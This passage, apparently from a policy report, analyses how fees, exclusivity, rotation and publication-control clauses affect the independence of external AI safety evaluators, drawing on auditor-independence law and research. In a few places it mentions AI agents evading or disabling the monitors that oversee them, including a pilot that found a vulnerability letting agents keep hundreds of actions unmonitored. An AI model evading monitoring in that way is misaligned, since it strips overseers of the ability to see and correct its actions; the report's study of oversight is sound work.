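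In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They decided to keep it and thought annual fees could grow to $100 million, according to an internal email that congressional investigators released after Enron collapsed. This does not prove that the consulting work made Andersen lenient, because the audit fees alone, at $25 million a year, could have given it a reason to be.

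Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bans the auditor of a listed company from selling that company eight kinds of service:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and opinions on whether the price of a deal is fair
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management and human resources functions
- investment banking, investment advice and share dealing
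- legal services and expert work unrelated to the audit.

The PCAOB can add to the list of banned services. Auditors may still sell other services, including most tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The ban mainly stops auditors from checking their own work or acting as the client's manager or advocate, and does less to limit auditors' total earnings.

The European Union's 2014 regulation bans a similar list of services and caps fees for permitted ones. Once an auditor has supplied permitted services to a client for three years in a row, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those years. If the average audit fee was €1 million, the auditor could earn up to €700,000 from these services.

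If the cap had applied to Enron and the audit fee had stayed at $25 million a year, Andersen could have done up to $17.5 million of other work for Enron each year. It would have lost $9.5 million but could still have earned $42.5 million a year from Enron. A cap reduces an auditor's incentive to protect consulting income, but a large client is still valuable to the auditor.

A cap on what Anthropic pays Accenture would also not cover the money that other businesses pay Accenture for help with Claude. American audit rules deal with such arrangements separately, by restricting business relationships between auditors and their clients. In the 1990s Ernst & Young audited PeopleSoft, a software company, while its consultants helped other businesses install PeopleSoft's products. Ernst & Young also sold software on which it paid royalties to PeopleSoft.

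In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months and ordered it to give up about $1.7 million in audit fees, because it had been in business with PeopleSoft while auditing it. The SEC had not claimed that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong. The case concerned both whether Ernst & Young was independent and whether it appeared so to investors, who had reason to doubt an auditor that was also its client's business partner. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic resembles this case more than it resembles Enron, though the SEC's auditor independence rules do not cover AI evaluations.

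### Do consulting fees make auditors lenient?

In 2001 the SEC began requiring listed companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. Researchers could then check whether companies that bought more consulting from their auditors had worse accounts. They reached different answers, partly because they looked for different signs that auditors had been lenient.

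*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used disclosures from 3,074 companies in the first half of 2001. Companies where non-audit services made up a larger share of the auditor's fees were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures. They also had larger discretionary accruals, meaning accruals that a statistical model could not explain by the company's ordinary business. Both results suggest that auditors gave these companies more freedom over their reported profits.

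DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 financially distressed companies in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They found no significant link between non-audit fees and an auditor's willingness to issue a going-concern report, which warns that a company might not survive. They argued that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees. However, fewer than 100 of these companies received a first warning, so the study could have missed a small effect.

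In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. They used accounting firms' detailed fee records for 1995 to 2000, before companies had to publish these figures. These records let them separate services that other researchers had grouped together.

| Service bought from the auditor | Link with later corrections to the accounts |
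|---|---|
| Financial information systems | No significant increase |
| Internal auditing | No significant increase |
| Tax services | Fewer corrections |
| Unspecified other services | Some evidence of more corrections |

Congress banned auditors from selling information systems and internal auditing to the companies they audit, but this study found no clear harm from either. Tax work may have helped, perhaps because it taught auditors more about the client. But well-run companies might be more likely to buy tax advice from their auditors, and corrections only show errors that someone found.

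The studies disagree less than they appear to, because an auditor could be strict about going-concern warnings and lenient about accruals. A company's collapse soon after a clean report is obvious, and investors may sue, whereas a slightly generous accrual may never attract attention. In the model, q and L are therefore higher for a missing going-concern warning than for a questionable accrual.

The link with accruals may also arise because fast-growing companies tend to have unusual accruals and may buy more consulting. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, adjusted for companies' financial performance and found no reliable link between the fee share and accruals that increased profit. The original finding is therefore fragile, though companies could still have used other accounting choices to make their results look better.

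Findings also depend on how fees are measured. A company that pays $300,000 for an audit and $700,000 for consulting has a higher consulting share than Enron did, but its fees are much smaller. Larcker and Richardson (2004), in *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices, and Corporate Governance*, found that a higher share of non-audit fees was associated with larger accruals, while higher total fees were associated with smaller ones. The association with fee share came from only about 8.5% of their sample, so an average across thousands of companies can hide a problem at a small number of them.

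Most of these studies also measured fees that clients had already agreed to pay, whereas an auditor's incentive depends on what it might earn later. *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Causholli, Chambers and Payne, 2014) found signs of weaker audits at companies that later bought more services from their auditors, but only before Sarbanes-Oxley. Future fees are relevant to Accenture because its partnership with Anthropic is meant to grow.

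The research does not show that consulting usually makes auditors lenient. There is somewhat more reason for concern when the judgement is subtle, leniency is unlikely to be exposed and the auditor hopes to sell more services later. AI safety reviews often meet the first two conditions, because their standards are vague and outsiders cannot see much of the evidence. The reassuring results on going-concern reports may therefore apply less well to these reviews.

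### Reviewers that also sell safety services

A reviewer has a conflict of interest if the developer first hires it to find and fix a model's flaws privately, then asks it to judge whether the model is safe. Any serious flaw it finds in the later review could show that its earlier work was poor. Red-teaming a model and reporting the results does not create a conflict by itself, because red-teaming is a form of evaluation.

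Several AI services resemble work that section 201 bans for financial auditors. The section does not apply to AI reviewers, so the comparisons below are analogies.

| Work for the developer | Problem if the same firm reviews the developer | Closest banned audit service |
|---|---|---|
| Running its internal red team | The firm may have to report flaws it missed | Internal auditing |
| Building its monitoring tools | The firm would judge its own product | Financial information systems |
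| Drafting its risk reports | The firm would check claims it wrote | Bookkeeping |
| Deciding whether to release a model | The firm would assess its own decision | Management functions |

Goodfire is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs. It could give OpenAI useful advice without being fully independent, but it would be a poor choice to certify later that OpenAI had monitored those runs properly. This conflict may last for some time after the work ends. The European ban on designing a client's financial controls covers the year before the audited period as well as the period itself, and a similar rule for AI would keep a firm from reviewing a monitoring system soon after building it.

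A ban on all advice would go too far, because it could rule out useful suggestions like those OpenAI received on its gpt-oss tests. A reviewer that finds a broken safeguard should be able to explain how to repair it. The conflict grows if the reviewer also sells the repair, because it then profits both from finding problems and from declaring them solved.

Selling safety tools to other customers can make a reviewer more independent. A firm that earns $2 million from reviewing a developer and $3 million from selling monitoring software to banks can better afford to lose the developer than a firm that earns only the $2 million. This would change if the software relied on the developer's models, because a harsh finding could then hurt the firm's sales to the banks.

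Large firms sometimes try to manage such conflicts by separating their teams. According to Clubic, METR's embedded team at Anthropic works apart from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those researchers cannot see its work. This protects Anthropic's information but does not stop an evaluator from caring about a colleague's contract. For Faculty, separation would also have to cover pay, promotion and the power to overrule findings. That would be difficult because Warner both leads the evaluators and is a senior executive of the company whose sales their findings could reduce.

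## Exclusivity and limits on working for rival developers

A developer that shows a reviewer its unreleased models may limit the reviewer's work for other developers to keep what the reviewer learns from reaching a competitor. Such a limit can also make the reviewer more dependent on the developer it is assessing, especially if the limit applies to the reviewer's whole organisation and not only to the people who saw the secrets.

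### Four restrictions

| Restriction | What the reviewer gives up | Evidence of its use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation may serve only one developer | All income and access from rival developers | No public example in a reviewer's contract |
| Named staff may not serve two developers at once | Some freedom to assign its staff | One unnamed source says developers discussed it; OpenAI imposes it on some subcontractors |
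| Staff must wait before joining a rival's project | Those people's help on rival projects during the wait | No public example in a reviewer's contract |
| The reviewer may not reuse its work | Tests or results it could have used elsewhere | OpenAI's published excerpts allow only noncommercial reuse that it has approved |

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to its sources. One source said the measures under discussion between developers and evaluators included preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, as The Indian Express reported.

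In that account, "evaluators" could mean individuals or organisations. METR has since placed a team at Anthropic while agreeing to assess OpenAI, so at least one organisation can serve both. Its agreements might still require different staff for each developer.

OpenAI has a written rule of this kind for other work. Its *Professional services security measures*, updated on 26 June 2026, apply to subcontractors that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf. At least 15 days before the work starts, a subcontractor must name everyone who will provide the services or have access to confidential data. These people may not provide similar services to another AI developer at the same time unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

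The subcontractor can assign other employees to OpenAI's rivals, and the rule sets no waiting period for people who finish their work for OpenAI. The rule covers subcontractors rather than outside assessors, for whom OpenAI has published separate confidentiality and publication terms. It shows that OpenAI is willing to let subcontractors serve its rivals as long as they use different people, but it is not evidence that METR or Apollo accepted the same condition.

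### Why developers want limits

According to ITPro, OpenAI says its embedded assessors may receive source code, training data and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Someone with this access might learn that OpenAI had spent months on a training method that failed. They could then save a competitor a lot of money by advising it to try something else, without copying any files. A confidentiality agreement would forbid this, but OpenAI would struggle to prove where the advice came from. It could much more easily check whether the person was working for a competitor.

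Another argument for secrecy is that leaked methods could help other companies build dangerous models sooner. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing evidence from METR's November assessment.

Companies have comparable worries about their auditors, who see their costs, contracts and plans. Aobdia (2015), in *Proprietary Information Spillovers and Supplier Choice*, found that competitors were less likely to share an audit firm when they had more sensitive information to protect. Kang, Lennox and Pandey (2022), in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, found a similar reluctance to share the individual partners who lead audits. Both studies show that companies fear leaks, but a company might avoid its competitor's auditor even if auditors never revealed anything.

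Takeovers provide more direct evidence. In *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2016), Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues found that buyers paid lower premiums when the target already had the same audit firm, as we would expect if useful information had reached the buyer. However, companies with the same auditor may be alike in other ways that affect the price.

Despite these concerns, four large firms audit most big listed companies, including many direct competitors. Their clients seem to accept that separate teams and professional rules provide enough protection. AI developers might reasonably want more, since a single training method could be worth billions of dollars and a researcher could easily remember it. But this mainly justifies restricting the people who have seen the method, because colleagues who haven't seen it can't leak it.

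### How exclusivity increases dependence

Suppose a reviewer earns $5 million a year. Developer A pays it $1.5 million, two rival developers pay $2 million between them, and banks and other customers pay the remaining $1.5 million. Developer A then asks for a clause barring the reviewer from working for other developers.

| | Before the clause | After the clause, same fee | After the clause, higher fee |
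|---|---|---|---|
| Income from Developer A | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Income from rival developers | $2 million | None | None |
| Income from other customers | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Total income | $5 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Developer A's share | 30% | 50% | 70% |

In the last column, Developer A fully compensates the reviewer for the business it gives up. The reviewer's total income stays the same, but the share that comes from Developer A rises from 30% to 70%. If an adverse report makes Developer A 40 percentage points less likely to renew, as in the earlier example, the reviewer's expected loss in the following year rises from $600,000 to $1.4 million.

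A waiting period that applied to the whole organisation after the contract ended would make this worse. If Developer A left and the reviewer could not work for Developer A's rivals for a year, the reviewer would have to survive on $1.5 million from its other customers and would probably have to dismiss most of its staff. The reviewer would know this, so Developer A would not need to threaten it.

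Exclusivity also weakens the deterrent that DeAngelo described, because a reviewer with only one developer as a client has fewer other clients to lose in a scandal. In the earlier model, exclusivity can raise V and lower L, and both changes make honest reporting less attractive.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers that charge nothing. METR says on its research page that it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. If METR could work with only one of them, losing that developer's cooperation would leave it without access to any unreleased models.

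Exclusivity could reduce a reviewer's fear that a harsh report on one developer will put off the rest, because an exclusive reviewer has only one developer to lose as a client. But the advantage is small, because other developers could still refuse to hire the reviewer afterwards.

### When a rival is the problem

Ties to a developer's competitor can also bias an evaluator. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the voluntary standard for independent evaluations, for being too relaxed about such ties. AEF-1 addresses whether evaluation staff also work for the developer under review or its direct competitors, and it requires evaluators to disclose any shares a competitor holds in them. But its rule against financial or organisational control covers only the developer under review, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking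 it.

A developer that controlled a reviewer could use it to judge a competitor too harshly, damaging the competitor's reputation or delaying a launch. Bak-Coleman cites a rule from two American heart associations for experts who write treatment guidelines. An expert with a relevant tie to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

This is a good argument for restricting ownership and control by rivals, but a weaker one for stopping a reviewer from selling ordinary reviews to rivals. A reviewer that earns $1 million from each of four developers on similar terms has little reason to favour one over another. If it earned all $4 million from one developer, it would have an obvious reason to favour that developer.

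### Does an important client get an easier audit?

Reynolds and Francis found that American audit offices were, if anything, stricter with their relatively large clients, probably because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity. Evidence from China shows that auditors' strictness with such clients can change when the penalties change.

In *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (2010), Chen, Sun and Wu measured how important each company was to the individual auditors who signed its report, and how often those auditors issued a modified opinion, which warns readers of a problem with the accounts. Auditors were less likely to issue these warnings to their more important clients from 1995 to 2000, when investors had little legal protection, but more likely to from 2001 to 2004, after regulation became stricter.

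Many other things changed in China over those years, and the study measured how often auditors gave warnings, not whether the warnings were right. Still, the earlier model would predict this reversal when exposure becomes more likely and more expensive.

External reviewers of AI developers work in conditions closer to those in 1990s China, since no regulator inspects their work and it is unclear who could sue them. The reassuring American results therefore give little support to exclusive contracts in AI. They may become more relevant if governments introduce real penalties for careless or dishonest reviews.

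### Fewer comparisons and fewer experts

Exclusivity would have made METR's joint study of four developers in early 2026 impossible. Each company shared its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing the joint report, and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

A reviewer that works for several developers can ask them all the same questions and judge the answers by the same standard. If each developer had its own reviewer, differences between reports might reflect the reviewers' methods more than the developers' safety. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so access to several developers does not guarantee a public ranking. But the reviewer can still notice that one company lacks a safeguard that the others have.

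The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, asks each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise. It also asks developers to let evaluators explain where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. This would make it harder for a developer to rely on one lenient reviewer, but it requires many more reviewers to be available.

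Exclusive contracts would quickly use up the supply of auditors. OpenAI engaged four organisations in November. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each engaged four exclusively, they would take 24 of the few dozen that Freedman estimated exist worldwide. Many auditors specialise in one kind of risk, so a developer looking for biology experts might find that its competitors had already hired them all. Large developers could sign exclusive contracts partly to keep good reviewers away from smaller competitors, though there is no evidence that any has done so.

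### Long relationships and rotation

A reviewer that can work for only one developer is also likely to stay with it for longer. It may become too trusting or too attached to its earlier conclusions. But it will also know the developer's systems better and may notice changes that a newcomer would miss. For example, the work of Apollo's current team at OpenAI builds on earlier joint research on training models not to scheme and on how models behave when they know someone is testing them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

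Financial regulators have tried to limit familiarity between auditors and clients by requiring rotation of the lead audit partner or the whole firm. The United States requires lead partners to leave an audit after five years but lets companies keep the same audit firm indefinitely. The European Union also requires listed companies to change firms, normally after ten years, though countries can allow longer.

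China requires the partners who sign a company's audit report to rotate after five years. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) compared Chinese companies' profit figures before and after their audits. The difference shows how much the auditors made each company correct, which outsiders can rarely see. Auditors required corrections more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year.

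The new partner may have brought a fresh perspective, while the departing one probably wanted to fix any problems before a successor found them. Rotation therefore worked partly as a check on earlier work that everyone knew was coming. However, the improvement appeared around the change of partner, so the study does not show that audits stayed better in later years. More corrections could also mean that the accounts were already worse, although there is no obvious reason for this to happen just as a partner was due to leave.

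The case for replacing the whole firm is weaker. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared American companies whose auditors had served them for different lengths of time. Accounts were less reliable in an auditor's first two or three years than in years four to eight, and the study found no decline in reliability after nine years or more. Most of these companies had changed auditors by choice, some perhaps because they were already in trouble, so the new auditors may not have caused all of the early unreliability.

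For AI, the evidence favours changing the people who lead a review but keeping the same organisation, at least until there are more organisations to choose from. A new METR team leader could read the previous team's notes and would have a reason to question them. A new organisation would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, which would take up a lot of a four-month engagement. If every suitable replacement had an exclusive contract with another developer, changing organisations would be impossible.

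### Narrower ways to protect secrets

Separate teams can protect most secrets without limiting which other clients an organisation can take. METR described its precautions in February 2026. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see what the model writes, and each evaluation has its own private copy of the software. METR also records and later reviews slips and near misses.

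These measures are harder to maintain in a small organisation, where the same few managers may supervise every team. They also reduce the quality of the work, since researchers who cannot see each other's evidence are less able to notice a shared problem or challenge a colleague's judgement. A reviewer could lessen this effect by letting a small internal panel see every team's conclusions, without the technical details that competitors would value.

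**Waiting periods for individuals** address what people remember from working with a developer. They should last only as long as that information is valuable. Details of an unreleased model may matter much less once it is released, while a general training method could stay useful for years. The six METR staff at Anthropic are more than 12% of METR's workforce, so even a six-month wait would noticeably reduce how many people METR could send to other developers. It could also encourage METR to keep sending the same people back to Anthropic, which would increase the familiarity that rotation is meant to prevent.

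The developer should not be free to waive the waiting period whenever it likes. OpenAI can approve exceptions to its rule for subcontractors, which is reasonable for ordinary consulting. In a reviewer's contract, the same power would let a developer reward a friendly reviewer by letting it take on more work. The two parties could largely avoid this by agreeing on the conditions for an exception before the review starts.

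Reuters' source also mentioned having the developer's employees observe embedded teams while they work. This would let the reviewer take any client it wanted, but the developer would see which problems the team was pursuing. The developer's employees might also speak less openly to the team with a colleague watching.

**Caps on income from one client** directly limit an auditor's financial dependence on that client. In the European Union, exceeding 15% starts a process that can end in the auditor's replacement. Britain is stricter for listed companies, whose auditors must normally step down if they expect the client to regularly provide more than 10% of their income.

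AI reviewers would find either limit very hard to meet. A reviewer paid equally by all six signatories of the White House accord, with no other income, would receive 16.7% of its income from each. The reviewer in the example would exceed 15% before it signed any exclusivity clause. To comply, it would have to find donors, government contracts or customers outside AI development. A cap that started at 30% and fell gradually as the market grew would be more realistic. Even at 30%, it would rule out the clause in the example, with or without the higher fee.

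A useful cap would also count only the income of the unit that does the work. Otherwise Faculty could depend almost entirely on Anthropic without breaching the cap, because Accenture is so large.

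## Confidentiality and control over publication

AI developers show external auditors unreleased models and internal records, so they want some control over what the auditors publish. This control can mislead the public even when every auditor is honest, because a developer may be able to block critical reports and allow favourable ones.

### OpenAI's contract clauses

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 come from agreements for testing models before release. They call the reviewer the "Supplier" and its output "Supplier Work Product", which presumably includes test results, notes and reports.

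Under the clause on reuse for research and education, either the reviewer "retains" the right to use this work or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. A company can normally license only what it owns, so at least some of these agreements seem to make OpenAI the owner of the reviewer's work. The excerpts include no clause that transfers ownership, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

A nonprofit that publishes its reports for free can easily meet the condition that reuse be noncommercial. It is less clear whether a for-profit firm could publish a report to attract new clients, because the excerpts don't define "commercial". The reviewer also needs written permission to reveal confidential information, and must get OpenAI's written approval before "any publication or disclosure", which could include a conference talk or an email to another researcher.

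The published clauses set no deadline for OpenAI to answer and don't limit its reasons for refusing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists several that appeared after such a review, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on the earlier model o1. These examples show that OpenAI approves some reports, but they don't show how often it refuses, because a refused report would stay private.

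"Confidential Information" covers almost anything the reviewer learns about OpenAI's business or technology during the work, as well as the reviewer's own work product. The reviewer's conclusions are therefore confidential as soon as it writes them down, even if they contain no trade secrets. There are exceptions for information that is already public, that the reviewer already had, or that it received from someone entitled to share it, but none for information about a danger to the public.

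Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is less strict. Confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. Researchers can publish noncommercial work based on the version of a model that OpenAI has released to the public. The excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the reviewer must try to limit them. This exception would cover a response to a subpoena, but not a voluntary warning to a regulator, unless another law protected the reviewer.

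The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a reviewer that didn't get approval to publish might be unable to explain why it had published nothing. Readers wouldn't know whether OpenAI had refused or the reviewer had found nothing interesting.

### An unwelcome finding about an unreleased model

Suppose that in March a reviewer finds that an unreleased model can switch off the software that monitors it. The reviewer tells OpenAI, which can start fixing the problem immediately. Under the published clauses, whether anyone else learns of it depends mainly on what OpenAI does next:

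- If OpenAI approves the report, the reviewer can publish it.
- If OpenAI refuses or never answers, the report stays private.
- If OpenAI releases the model in May, the reviewer can repeat the test on the public version. The less strict excerpt would let it publish the new results without approval, but the stricter one requires approval for every publication. The March results may remain secret in either case, because the stricter excerpt treats each unreleased "snapshot" of a model as non-public.
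- If OpenAI keeps the model for its own use, the finding stays confidential for two years under the less strict excerpt, or longer if it is a trade secret. The stricter excerpt has no time limit.

The reviewer therefore has the weakest right to publish when the public most needs its report. Anyone can test a released model, but the reviewer may be the only outsider who has seen one that OpenAI uses internally. Secrecy also lowers q in the earlier model, because a reviewer that hides a problem is unlikely to be found out if nobody else can examine the model or the evidence.

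### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's system, which it described in October 2026, gives reviewers more control over publication as they gain access.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve the report | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the reviewer may challenge publicly | None named |
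| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly which tier Faculty is in. According to NDTV, it did say that its partnerships other than METR's came with more limited access and publication rights. It has justified requiring new reviewers to get its approval before publishing by saying that they are still learning how its models operate and building a working relationship. A right to comment on drafts would also help correct a newcomer's mistakes, without letting Anthropic block an accurate but embarrassing report.

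METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic has removed and whether it agrees with the removal, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. However, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the legal powers that bank inspectors have.

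A redaction right is narrow only if the list of things a developer may remove is narrow. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that redactions would cover areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason seems broader than any of these areas, though the list may have been incomplete. It is also hard to apply narrowly to a study of how much AI speeds up AI research, because the best evidence of a large speed-up might also show competitors how to achieve one.

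### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The four developers studied in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had no right to approve the public report. However, after METR had written its private reports, the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose, so METR had editorial control but still had to leave out any such information they did not approve. METR called this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones, in which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

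The companies received a draft a week before planned publication. METR told them this was a notice, not a request for approval, but made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. The report includes a summary statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR could have qualified this statement if it had disagreed. It says that companies removed a number of interesting details supporting its key claims, but that these did not meet its threshold for a qualification or a note.

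This criterion protects readers from conclusions that hidden evidence contradicts, but it does less for readers who want to judge the evidence themselves. Suppose METR knows of ten incidents in which agents evaded a monitor, and a company removes nine of them from the report. METR has seen all ten, so its conclusion doesn't change, but a reader who sees only one might reasonably dismiss it as a fluke. The more evidence a developer removes, the more readers have to trust the reviewer, and the more the reviewer's own conflicts of interest matter.

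The companies' right to leave the study silently can further distort the published findings. METR prepared its private reports before that right expired, so a company could have left because it disliked its results.

Suppose ten companies join a study and four of them have serious gaps in their safeguards. If two of those four withdraw and the public report doesn't mention it, the report covers eight companies, two of which have gaps, so the problem seems to affect 25% of companies instead of 40%. If the report disclosed the two withdrawals, readers would know that between 20% and 40% of the original ten had gaps.

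METR's report names four participants and mentions no departures, but it would look the same if a fifth company had joined and left. The option to leave also gives the companies that stay more bargaining power, because a reviewer that resists a redaction too firmly could lose a company's whole contribution. METR knew about these weaknesses and said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company might have refused to join without the option to leave, so the alternative may have been a smaller study or none at all.

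### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company's principles for assessments also included time to fix findings before publication. The strict editorial control that Reuters' sources described in early October would be hard to reconcile with that independence.

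A person who knew about developers' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters, in the report carried by The Indian Express, that information developers consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, a reviewer might want to report that a developer had tried several ways of stopping a model from deceiving people and that all but one had failed. This could help readers judge how reliable the remaining method was, but it could also help a competitor avoid the failed ones.

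Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it would have the right to approve reports by new evaluators. That right gives Anthropic significant control over them, which partly supports Reuters' account.

OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Some of its earlier agreements were more restrictive than this account suggests. The clauses it published in 2025 require written approval, and a pilot in the summer of 2026 had stricter terms on disclosing redactions.

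In that pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the researchers had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose those redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

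Keeping some of this secret was reasonable because a detailed description of a weakness could help someone exploit it. That reason weakens once the developer has fixed the problem. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The public therefore had only a short summary of the problems and OpenAI's word that it had fixed them. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

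### OpenAI's November agreements

When OpenAI announced its four embedded assessments in November, it set out protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing findings. The protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", which normally give a developer time to fix a flaw before details become public. OpenAI said the assessors could publish after it had redacted confidential information, but the terms vary by assessor.

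Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI will see the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if this meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

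Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If that model turned out to be much more deceptive than the released ones, Transluce could not tell the public. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. Unlike the researchers under review, the committee is independent of OpenAI's executives, so it could still act on a serious finding, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

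Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

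This rule would keep rumours and misunderstandings out of a report, which is reasonable because employees are sometimes wrong about their own company. But it could also keep out an employee's true claim if the only proof is in records that Apollo may not see. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates security risks or would compromise intellectual property. OpenAI could therefore decline to confirm a claim and also refuse the records needed to check it, though Apollo could then report that it had been unable to answer the question.

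Less is public about who controls publication for METR and Goodfire. METR will choose its own priorities within the training run and access it has agreed on with OpenAI. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the collaboration progresses.

Mowshowitz's main criticism was that the assessments fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He thought this looked like a retreat, but hoped the pilots would be a step towards what Altman had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

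Mother Jones argued that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors may examine. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which gives it a conflict of interest, but the assessors' published terms support much of its description. Its argument is stronger for what assessors can examine than for what they can publish, because Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions have affected their conclusions.

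### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer's right to publish is less useful if employees are afraid to talk to it. CNBC reported that Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October, linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI attributed the dismissals to how they had handled sensitive information.

According to Boise State Public Radio, Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so talking to evaluators had been part of his job. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information that OpenAI had not approved for sharing. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, outsiders would need to know what the employees shared, what they were allowed to share and how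 OpenAI treated similar breaches that did not involve evaluators, none of which appears to be public.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed researchers and third parties. This is a second-hand account from someone in a dispute with the company, but the reaction is plausible, because an employee who isn't sure what they are allowed to say may avoid evaluators altogether.

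The November terms for Apollo do little to ease this fear. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee concerned about their manager's work would therefore have to let the company know they wanted to talk. In DeAngelo's terms, this reduces the chance that a reviewer discovers a problem, so a right to publish freely would not make up for it. The letter signed by more than 200 researchers asked for protection from retaliation as well as independent control of findings.

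### Vetoes, redactions and comment periods

| Developer's right | What it can keep from the public | What readers can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The whole report | Possibly nothing, including whether a review took place |
| Broad redaction right, with no right to disclose redactions | Most of the evidence, and perhaps some conclusions | The remaining findings, without knowing what is missing |
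| Narrow redaction right, with disclosure | Specified kinds of evidence | The conclusions, and how redactions affect them |
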